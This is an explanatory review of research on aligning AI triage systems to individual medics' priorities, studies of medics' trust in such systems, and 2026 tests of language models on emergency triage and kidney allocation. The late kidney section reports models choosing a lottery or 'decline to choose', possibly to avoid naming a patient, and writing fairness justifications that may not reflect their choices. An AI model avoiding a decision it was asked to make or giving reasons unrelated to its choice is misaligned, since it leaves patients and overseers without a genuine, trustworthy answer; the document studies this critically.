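An algorithm can get a perfect score and still make different choices from the medic. Suppose the medic declines to save the most lives only in probes 9 and 10, while the algorithm declines only in probes 1 and 2. Both have the profile (0.8, 0.2), so the score is 1, yet they disagree on four of the ten probes. The profile also leaves out any good reason the medic may have had for treating probes 9 and 10 differently.

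### Describing the attribute to a language model

The simplest way to give a language model a medic's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using 62 written triage scenarios that cover six attributes. Protocol focus is a tendency to follow rules without exception, and continuing care is a tendency to stay with current patients. Moral desert favours patients who have behaved well. The other three are fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism, which here means trying to get the best result for the whole group.

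The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write a description of an attribute and of how someone high or low on it behaves.
2. The language model receives one of these descriptions with a scenario and several possible choices. It writes out its reasoning and then picks a choice.
3. The program repeats this five times with the "high" description and five times with the "low" one.
4. If the target is high, each pick made under the "high" description adds a point to that choice, and each pick made under the "low" description subtracts one. The choice with the most points wins.

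Suppose the model picks patient A three times and patient B twice under the "high" description, then A once and B four times under the "low" one. A scores 3 − 1 = 2 and B scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the system selects A for treatment. Subtracting the "low" picks helps remove any preference the model has regardless of the description. If it picked A every time under both descriptions, A would score 5 − 5 = 0.

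Hu and colleagues counted how often each model picked the choice labelled with the target level. The table gives the percentage for high targets first and low targets second:

| Model | No description | With description | With description and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4, 50.6 | 79.6, 76.1 | 83.0, 86.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5, 45.5 | 73.0, 64.2 | 80.5, 84.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 60.6, 39.4 | 58.3, 38.6 | 46.5, 48.9 |

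The method worked well for two of these models and failed for Falcon, possibly because Falcon handles such instructions differently. However, the target was not a real medic. Each scenario's writer labelled the choices, at least one other researcher reviewed the labels, and the team meant the labels to be obvious to a human reader. The results therefore show that a language model can recognise which choice fits a description, but not whether the description fits a particular medic.

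These models date from 2023. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer models, using descriptions without the voting step. Average accuracy ranged from 66% to 75%, and a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Small differences mean little because some attributes have very few scenarios. Protocol focus, for example, has three, each tested with a high and a low target, so a single answer changes its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

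In one example, alignment works as intended but makes the more seriously injured patient wait. A car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no target, the language model treats the thief first for that reason. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first because they have more "moral merit".

### Scoring each option

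A description can convey "high" or "low" easily, but "0.8 on one attribute and 0.6 on another" less easily. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the language model only to score the options, and uses a formula to choose among them.

For each attribute, the model receives a definition, an explanation of the 0-to-1 scale, and five scored examples that resemble the new case. It scores all the options together, writing a reason before each score. In one version, the program runs the model five times and averages the scores. The program then treats each option as a point, with one coordinate per attribute, and chooses the option closest to the target.

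Suppose a medic has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.6. A soldier from the medic's unit, patient A, has driven drunk and hit a civilian, patient B, and both are injured. These made-up scores show how the rule decides:

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A first | 0.1 | 0.9 | √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76 |
| Treat B first | 0.9 | 0.1 | √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51 |

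The system treats the civilian first. For a medic with the same merit focus but an affiliation focus of 0.95, the distances become 0.70 for A and 0.86 for B, so the system treats the soldier first.

This method has practical advantages over a description. The program can score the options once and reuse the scores for any medic, and anyone who questions a decision can see which score produced it. Adams and colleagues report that the method matched targets better than two other methods as the number of attributes increased, but they tested it on everyday moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. The software company Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says its developers also used the method in the programme's triage work.

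The distance formula does not account for how badly anyone is hurt. Suppose patient A has a severed artery and patient B has a broken wrist. If the scores for blame and unit stay the same, the first medic's system still treats B while A bleeds to death. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision. That step might remove blame from this calculation, but the formula would still need a way to account for the artery.

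The rule can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose a medic favours members of their own unit in 60% of close cases, and the researchers record an affiliation focus of 0.6. If one option scores 1 and the other scores 0, the first is always closer to the medic's score, at a distance of 0.4 rather than 0.6, so the system favours the medic's unit in every such case. A system could instead favour the unit at random with a 60% probability, but this would reproduce how often the medic favours the unit without reproducing the reasons.

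### Retrieving similar decisions

Medics can also learn from remembered cases, and a third kind of system imitates this. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, uses case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. As Cohn and colleagues describe it, the program stores past triage decisions with the patients' clinical features and the profile of the person who decided. For a new patient, it looks for cases that match both the patient and the target medic. It also runs simulations to estimate how the patient's condition may change, and updates its choice of cases accordingly.

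For example, the program might find that a medic with the target profile once left a patient with a stable leg wound to look for other casualties after an explosion. If the new patient has a similar wound, the program recommends searching. But if the bleeding is getting worse, the old case is a poor match, and the program should use one in which the medic stayed.

This approach can represent an exception that no one has stated as a general rule, provided the library contains a similar case. It can also preserve a mistake, because the library records what people did, not whether they were right.

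*Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that checks the program's output against professional standards, including the US military's guidelines for treating casualties in combat. Guidelines don't cover every situation, and their best option may be impossible on a battlefield, so the framework also accepts a departure from them if similar past decisions support it. This is sensible when medics departed from the guidelines because they had run out of a drug, but dangerous if they did so to favour their own unit, since their past decisions would then appear to justify the bias. Someone has to decide which departures were justified before the program can use them as precedents.

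### Do medics trust a system that decides as they do?

DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without saying which was which, and to ask which of the three they would delegate to. Early results were mixed.

Cohn and colleagues tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute, which they attributed partly to unclear scenarios and partly to using only about 12 probes per attribute. In the next study, they added a numerical estimate of how serious each patient's injuries were and showed participants the options the system had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for the priority on saving the most lives, but not for the priority on quality of life.

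The team then developed a new way to calculate profiles, using a larger group's answers as a reference, and applied it to the same study. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the researchers developed it after alignment on quality of life had failed to predict trust under the old one. Only a new study can show whether that link is real.

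The strongest peer-reviewed support comes from an article that appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* reports two studies of mass casualty decisions. In the first, closer alignment between decision-makers predicted more trust across six attributes. The second was more medically realistic and added two kinds of AI system, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the AI.

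The best-known figures for military medics come from the slides by McVay and colleagues, which have not gone through peer review. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. Each participant first answered questions that measured the four attributes, and the researchers used the answers to select the AI targets that matched the participant most and least closely. Participants then saw decisions by aligned, baseline and misaligned systems and rated their trust in each.

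Participants tended to trust systems more when the systems were more closely aligned with them, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but even the larger one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

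The two results are compatible. If every participant trusted the aligned system slightly more than the baseline, but some rated all systems high and others rated them all low, alignment would explain little of the variation in ratings, yet everyone would pick the aligned system when forced to choose. The 85% therefore shows that medics consistently preferred one system to the other, but not how many would have delegated to either if they could have refused both, or how many would have preferred a human colleague.

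The figure equals the programme's goal. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and raised the target for choosing aligned systems over baselines from 60% to 85%.

McVay and colleagues used virtual reality, where participants had more freedom to act, to test whether answers to written probes predict what people do at a scene. They report that the attributes predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients, how close they stayed and how they responded to threats. Strong links would be good evidence that the attributes measure more than a style of answering questions. But the slides give no figures for these links, so a reader cannot tell how much of people's behaviour the attributes predict.

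British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's defence science laboratory (Dstl), describes the method. Participants made decisions on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, while researchers measured their merit focus, affiliation focus and the priority they gave to patients' expected length and quality of life. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. The organisers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl published the story in March 2026 without announcing any results.

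When researchers hide that an AI made the decisions, they can study reactions to the decisions without prejudice for or against machines, but a medic in the field would know that the decisions came from an AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI because they expected it to be easier to control. Knowing that the decision-maker is a machine could therefore raise or lower trust, and researchers cannot predict which from a blind trial.

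### Agreement and soundness

DARPA (2024) says it wants to advance AI until "we're willing to trust it and not be foolish to do so." The trials measure willingness to trust the AI, but that trust would be foolish if the AI made bad decisions.

Smith and colleagues provide a reason for caution. In their pilot, 263 people with no medical or triage training made choices in triage scenarios, then saw an artificial decision-maker face a similar case and make the same choice or the opposite one. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when it made the same choice. Agreement therefore raised participants' trust even though they were not trained to judge whether either choice was medically sound.

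It is also unclear whether explanations would correct this. Ratings were lower when the decision-maker gave no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the choice. Their statistical model does not support this, because leaving out explanations had a smaller estimated effect among people who agreed, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

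For an experienced medic, agreement is better evidence of good judgement. A colleague who makes the same hard choices may well have noticed the same things, so it can be reasonable to trust them more. But this holds only if the medic's own judgement is good, because a medic who regularly underestimates internal bleeding would find a system with the same fault reassuring.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI considers not only whether it shares their priorities, but also how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. An algorithm could share a medic's values perfectly and still misread a pulse, or know whom to evacuate and be unable to call a helicopter. The paper concludes that trusting an AI with whatever problem arises would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its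 beliefs, which people rarely have.

A better trial would vary alignment and medical soundness separately. Medics would see two systems that share their priorities and two that don't, and one system in each pair would make serious clinical errors. If medics delegated more often to the aligned system that made errors than to the misaligned one that didn't, alignment would be creating undeserved trust. If they rejected both systems that made errors and used alignment only to choose between the other two, the programme's approach would look much safer.

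### Copying a bias

An affiliation focus of 0.9 may accurately describe a medic who neglects outsiders. A system that matches it perfectly gets the highest possible alignment score, and that medic will probably find its decisions reasonable. The injured outsiders, who have the most to lose, have no part in the measurement.

Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases. They give the example of a medic with a strong preference for quality of life, whose system might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority.

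Copying a medic's priorities can also spread their biases. Dstl hopes that AI guided by an experienced medic's principles could help to triage larger groups more quickly. A medic who favours their own unit affects only the patients they reach, but if an army put that medic's profile on 500 devices, the bias would affect everyone those devices triaged. The biases of different medics would also no longer partly cancel out. It is also harder to say who is responsible for a bad decision when a medic has delegated it, as a later section discusses.

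The programme responds that it intends to add alignment to competence. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". Cohn and colleagues likewise say that personalised systems should complement standard medical doctrine, not override it.

This is a good answer if the medical check comes first. In the case of the severed artery and the broken wrist, a check on urgency would rule out treating the wrist first, so the medic's views about blame would not affect the decision. The algorithm would use the medic's profile only to choose between patients with nearly equal medical claims. This could still be useful, because START and SALT leave such choices to the rescuer.

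In the example of the thief, however, the target of high moral desert changed the order of treatment even though one patient's injuries were clearly more serious. The scenarios also come from a dataset designed so that the attribute determines the correct answer, so a system scores well by following the profile whatever the injuries. A test of alignment added to competence would need cases where the system should ignore the profile, and would count following it as an error.

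An algorithm could choose between patients with equal injuries by lottery instead of copying the medic. Persad and colleagues would use a lottery for near-equals, which gives each patient the same chance. An algorithm that copied a medic's preference for their own unit would give outsiders a lower chance every time. It may be fair to copy other preferences, such as whether to take a small risk for a better expected result, because they do not disadvantage any particular group. The argument for alignment is therefore much stronger for some attributes than for others.

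### Cases that the attributes do not describe

The courier case shows that a short list of attributes may cover little. Neither the hospital patient nor the stranger is to blame, and the medic does not know whether either belongs to their unit, so merit focus and affiliation focus do not help the medic choose between them. Personal safety matters only if stopping is dangerous. Search or stay seems closest, but it is unclear how to apply it because the medic has not been searching for the stranger and is not treating the hospital patient, although the patient is relying on the delivery.

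None of the four attributes covers the promise to deliver the blood. The priority people give to the success of a mission is more relevant, and Cohn and colleagues measured it in an early study with ten participants. If the system added that attribute and gave the choice to drive on a fixed score for it, a system matched to a medic with a strong focus on the mission could, like the dutiful agent, drive past the stranger to deliver routine mail. To avoid this, the score would have to depend on how much the delivery matters and whether it can still arrive in time. Commitment preservation is based on the second of these calculations.

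Cohn and colleagues assume that an attribute stays stable while behaviour changes with the circumstances. They say a medic who wants to save the most lives may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to more critical patients once enough are safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless the researchers predict in advance when the medic will switch. Otherwise, they can describe almost any change of behaviour as a new expression of the same attribute. Some changes don't reflect a stable preference at all, as with the participants in the kidney interviews who changed their minds part-way through.

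The probes also supply information that a medic on the road would have to gather. Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into understanding the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out, and they designed their scenarios to test the second stage. The text states who is injured and lists the possible actions. When participants in the 32-person trial found the choices unclear, the researchers added injury scores to make the relevant trade-off easier to see. Supplying the facts makes it easier to measure people's preferences, but two medics with identical profiles could still act very differently on the road if only one of them notices that the stranger has stopped breathing.

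## How do current language models choose between patients?

In triage, a language model can judge how urgently one patient needs care, which clinicians can usually check. It can also choose between patients with similar medical needs, where the answer depends on values. Researchers tested both abilities in 2026, mostly without giving the models a particular medic's profile to follow. The urgency tests included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the tests of choices between patients included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. None of the studies included the strongest models available in October 2026, so the results may not hold for them.

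### Judging urgency

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), an early machine ethics benchmark, tested how well six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could assign 87 patients to the START categories. The patients came from training materials for START and its children's version. All the models except Mistral 7B consistently beat random guessing. The GPT and Claude models mostly erred by assigning patients too many resources, and the two open models by assigning too few. Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian, or to follow duties, either made no clear difference or lowered its accuracy. This makes sense if the task is to apply a protocol, because START sorts patients by signs such as breathing rate, whatever moral theory the rescuer holds.

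In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to care, and whether something in the text played down the symptoms.

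The service under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It erred in the opposite direction with minor complaints, sending about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to the digital-health news site DHInsights (2026). Its mistakes tended towards the middle of the urgency scale, which a peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper thought probably reflected the distribution of cases in the training data.

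epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, adds that the service correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke. When the text played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect.

The 52% is based on only four cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed the data and counted 64 clear emergencies among the 960 responses, with 16 versions of each case. A system that always recognised two of the four cases and always missed the other two would score 50%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health. The 52% also excludes another 384 responses about patients who physicians judged to need urgent attention but not necessarily an emergency department.

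### The price of a false alarm

Yamin and colleagues argue that a model can miss an emergency without being ignorant of medicine. Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has a 20% chance of needing emergency care. One thinks that missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, and the other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. If r is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral, a doctor who wants to keep the expected cost low should refer the patient when

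P(emergency) > 1 / (1 + r)

The two doctors make the same diagnosis, but the first advises going to hospital because their threshold is about 9% (1/11), while the second advises waiting because theirs is 50%.

To separate the two ingredients in language models, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an emergency and then, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They then found the value of r that best explained the recommendations. They tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4, each with three different amounts of reasoning.

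With no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with false alarms in about 10%. Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time, ranked the cases well. Their probability estimates were higher for a randomly chosen emergency than for a randomly chosen other case 95% to 99% of the time.

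Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported under-triage came from an unstated preference against unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in false alarms.

This last result does not fully fit their explanation. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms. If false alarms did not increase, the model must have used its own probability estimates poorly in its earlier recommendations, and the new instruction seems to have corrected that as well. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms. They also found that the models they tested leaned moderately or strongly towards safety by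 default. The service's high threshold for referring people may therefore have come from its own instructions or safeguards, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

The good rankings also depend on the same four emergencies. The corresponding figures were 88% to 94% on a larger set of 1,248 cases, which added textbook emergencies and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies.

A hospital could use this method to set its own priorities, but it would have to check that the model follows them. GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely. The two Claude models changed their choices in the right direction but not by enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed theirs when they ran with little or no reasoning.

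Choosing a cost ratio can involve choosing between patients, even when the model judges only one patient's urgency. An unnecessary referral takes up some of that patient's time, but in a crowded department it also delays everyone behind them, which can be fatal after a mass casualty incident. A model that rates one person's urgency at home has no information about the queue, so whoever sets the threshold has to make an assumption about it.

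### A letter or a sentence

The required answer format can also produce apparent triage failures. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 60 ChatGPT Health cases and gave them to three small open models. Each model received every case description twice, once with instructions to pick a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department) and once with freedom to answer in its own words. Two larger language models then assigned each free answer to one of the four levels.

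| Model | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, free answer | Multiple-choice errors: not urgent enough, too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 20, 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 4, 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 12, 3 |

The multiple-choice format lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy and raised Qwen's, though the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. Most of the answers Gemma got right in free text but wrong in multiple choice were off by one level of urgency. In 14 cases, it chose "see a doctor in a few weeks" from the list when the patient needed one within 48 hours. Shuffling which letter went with which option raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%, almost as high as its free-text accuracy. Much of its apparent tendency to underrate urgency therefore depended on how the options were lettered.

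Fraile Navarro and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. As a model read the description, a simple statistical test could detect from this activity whether the case was an emergency, equally well in both formats. The test was less accurate just before the model chose its answer, and in Qwen it did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the format probably affects how the model selects an answer, not how it reads the case. But the test does not show whether the model used the information that the test detected. When the researchers altered the internal features associated with the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

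Format can matter in larger models too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised an asthma emergency in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they answered freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter. These results came from repeated runs of a single emergency. Over the full set of cases, the advantage of natural conversation was much smaller (70.1% versus 63.6%).

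The original 52% may therefore be a weaker guide to the advice ChatGPT Health's users receive than it appears, because users do not ask for a letter. But emergencies were also missed in free answers. DHInsights reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger and still advised the patient to wait.

### Fixing on the first complaint

All these tests give the model its information at once, but a nurse or medic has to form a judgement while still learning the facts. The stranger in the courier case might first complain of a sore wrist, and only later mention that he hit his head and takes blood thinners.

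Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models revise their judgement in such conversations. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen 3.5. Each model rated a patient's urgency on a five-level scale after the first four turns of a conversation with a nurse, and again at four later points. The score was 1 for perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and larger mistakes lowered it more.

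On complete written records, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59. Every model did worse on conversations about the same kinds of patients, and including more of the conversation did not generally improve scores. Removing the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, changed the scores, but removing later turns hardly did. The models also tended to choose the second and third triage levels whatever the patient's condition, much as ChatGPT Health's errors tended towards the middle.

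In another test, the models could wait for more information before deciding. Three experienced clinicians took the same test on the same 50 conversations and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.30, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.22. The clinicians usually waited until late in the conversation, while most of the models decided within the first half.

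The models picked up some of the later facts. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs from the later turns of a conversation, the two models found more in the most urgent cases. But as a conversation went on, the probability that the four open models assigned to the correct triage level fell, on average, to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value.

Language models generated most of these conversations, because privacy rules prevent access to real ones. The simulation could explain some of the drop from the written records. However, the clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to answer correctly, and the models also did not improve with more turns in 50 conversations written by clinicians. Turning on extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, did not remove the problem.

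These findings also limit what we can conclude when models outperform physicians. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that outperformed attending physicians on real emergency cases at every stage tested. But even at the first stage, the model worked from physicians' notes, so someone had already decided which of the patient's remarks mattered.

### Two patients and one kidney

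Suppose instead that both patients need treatment equally urgently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the only available kidney. Whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patients A and B are alike except that B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, any of which can damage the kidneys. B has stopped, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The model can give the kidney to A, give it to B, or leave the choice to chance.

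Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every case ten times, and they compared the results with people's answers in an earlier study by Chan and colleagues. The responsibility ratings in the first three rows come from a related set of cases, which included unhealthy eating and patients who had not stopped.

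| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the organ failure (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| It would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| If A gets the kidney for this reason, it is B's own fault (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Choose at random | 29.2% | 82.6% |

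The models and the people rated B's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically but chose differently. About two-thirds of people (67.6%) gave the kidney to A, whereas models with extended reasoning did so in 9.4% of cases and the other models in 24.7%. Although the models rated B as responsible, this mostly did not affect who got the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues call this disconnect the judgment-consequence gap. Most models also chose at random when the scarce treatment was a new lung cancer drug or a hip replacement.

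Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose B in roughly 20% of cases, while people chose B in 3.2%.

The models also gave more weight than people did to what B had known. When B had no easy way to learn about the risk, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the organ failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 on a seven-point scale, while people's ratings hardly changed. The models treated false advice that the behaviour was safe much like having no information, even if the advice came from an AI.

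Extended reasoning raised the models' ratings of B's responsibility for the organ failure and for missing out on the kidney. It also increased the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap, but the change in choices came mainly from two models. The share of cases in which DeepSeek V4 Pro chose A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's share fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose A in at most 5% of cases with or without extended reasoning, so their shares could fall very little.

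### Is it a mistake to draw lots?

Hosseini and colleagues call the difference between the models' choices and people's a "misalignment", but they do not say that the people are right. A survey can show what most people would do, but it cannot show whether blame *should* affect who gets a kidney. Even the people surveyed did not clearly endorse using blame. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour, they gave an average rating of 3.9, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

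There is a reasonable case for counting blame here. The patients have equal prospects and the medical facts do not decide between them, so blame would only break a tie. B took a risk with the kind of organ both now need, and A may feel wronged by having only the same chance as B.

One argument against allocating by blame is that B may have had little choice, since addiction can leave a person with little control and many people never hear about the risks. Doctors who allocate by blame must also investigate how their patients have lived and explain why smoking counts against someone when a dangerous sport does not. None of the eight principles that Persad and colleagues list gives priority to the less blameworthy patient, and they would use a lottery between near-equals. A model that chooses at random here therefore departs from the majority, but a respectable position in medical ethics supports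 its choice.

It is less clear whether the models were applying that position or avoiding a decision. A person might choose a lottery because they think A and B should have equal chances, or because they want to avoid responsibility and will take any option that does not name a patient.

Some of the evidence favours the first reading. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2025 kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, in which language models rarely chose to flip a coin when patients differed in age, dependents or general health. Models can evidently choose when patients differ in a way many people consider relevant. In the hip replacement cases, where smoking can slow healing, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning favoured the non-smoker 85% of the time, although it had always chosen at random in the kidney and lung cancer cases. It seems to have treated smoking as a medical risk rather than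 a fault, but most models showed no such shift.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried different wordings of the third option on five models:

| Wording of the third option | How often models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The models chose the third option less often when it was worded "decline to choose" (last row), which suggests that some of their answers depended on giving the patients equal chances. But they still chose it more often than not, even though anyone committed to a lottery should reject it because it gives the kidney to nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time under all four wordings, so it is unclear whether they favoured equal chances or simply avoided naming a patient.

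The models were also less consistent than a firm principle would require. Random choices fell from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation. The models chose A in 24.2% of cases when B had known the risk, but in only 7.5% when B could not easily have known. At least some of the models therefore gave some weight to B's knowledge, which should make no difference if blame should never affect who gets a kidney.

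Hosseini and colleagues report that in 97% of the cases where a model rated B as highly responsible and still chose at random, it wrote that B was responsible and then gave fairness as its reason. This is useful evidence that the models had not overlooked B's behaviour, but weaker evidence of why they chose as they did, because a model can write a justification that played no part in its choice, and the researchers identified these reasons mainly by searching for keywords.

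A more direct test would gradually widen the gap between the patients' chances of surviving the operation. A lottery would still be reasonable if A's chance were 90% and B's were 89%, but hardly anyone would defend one if B's were 30%. A model that applied a principle about near-equals should switch from a lottery to choosing A somewhere between those two cases, and at about the same point however the researchers worded the options.

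### One model and 25 physicians

Doctors disagree about hard cases, so it matters whether a model reflects that range of opinion or always gives one side. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. In one, a doctor must choose whether to send a psychiatric patient home or keep them in hospital against their will. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once.

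The physicians were often divided. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option, and the median split was 18 to 7. Each model, by contrast, usually gave the same answer every time. Eleven of the 12 models gave ten identical answers out of ten on at least half the dilemmas. The models' answers were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians.

A model's consistency across repeated runs is not directly comparable to agreement among physicians, because asking one model ten times resembles asking one doctor ten times rather than asking ten doctors. A single physician might well have been consistent too, although many people in earlier kidney studies changed their answers from one occasion to the next. Priorities varied from model to model about as much as they did from physician to physician, with no significant difference between the two groups.

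Chandak and colleagues measured those priorities with a formula much like the ones researchers have fitted to people's choices between kidney patients. It uses four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Physicians scored each option +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither, and the formula takes the difference between the two options' scores. Keeping the psychiatric patient in hospital does good and avoids harm but violates autonomy and justice, while letting them go does the reverse. The differences are therefore +2 for doing good and for avoiding harm, and −2 for autonomy and for justice.

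Suppose a doctor gives doing good and avoiding harm a weight of 0.2 each, autonomy 0.5 and justice 0.1. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.4, which gives a 40% chance of keeping the patient in hospital. If the weight on autonomy were 0.1, the total would be +0.4 and the chance 60%. The researchers inferred the weights from the 50 choices and converted them into percentages.

Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These four might be less likely to accept a patient's decision to refuse a recommended treatment.

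The exact percentages depend partly on which physicians marked the options. When other physicians marked them, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, though the models furthest from the physicians were largely the same. Most of the example dilemmas are also about how to treat one patient rather than which patient to treat. The values they measure matter in triage, but a model that gives little weight to autonomy will not necessarily favour one patient over another.

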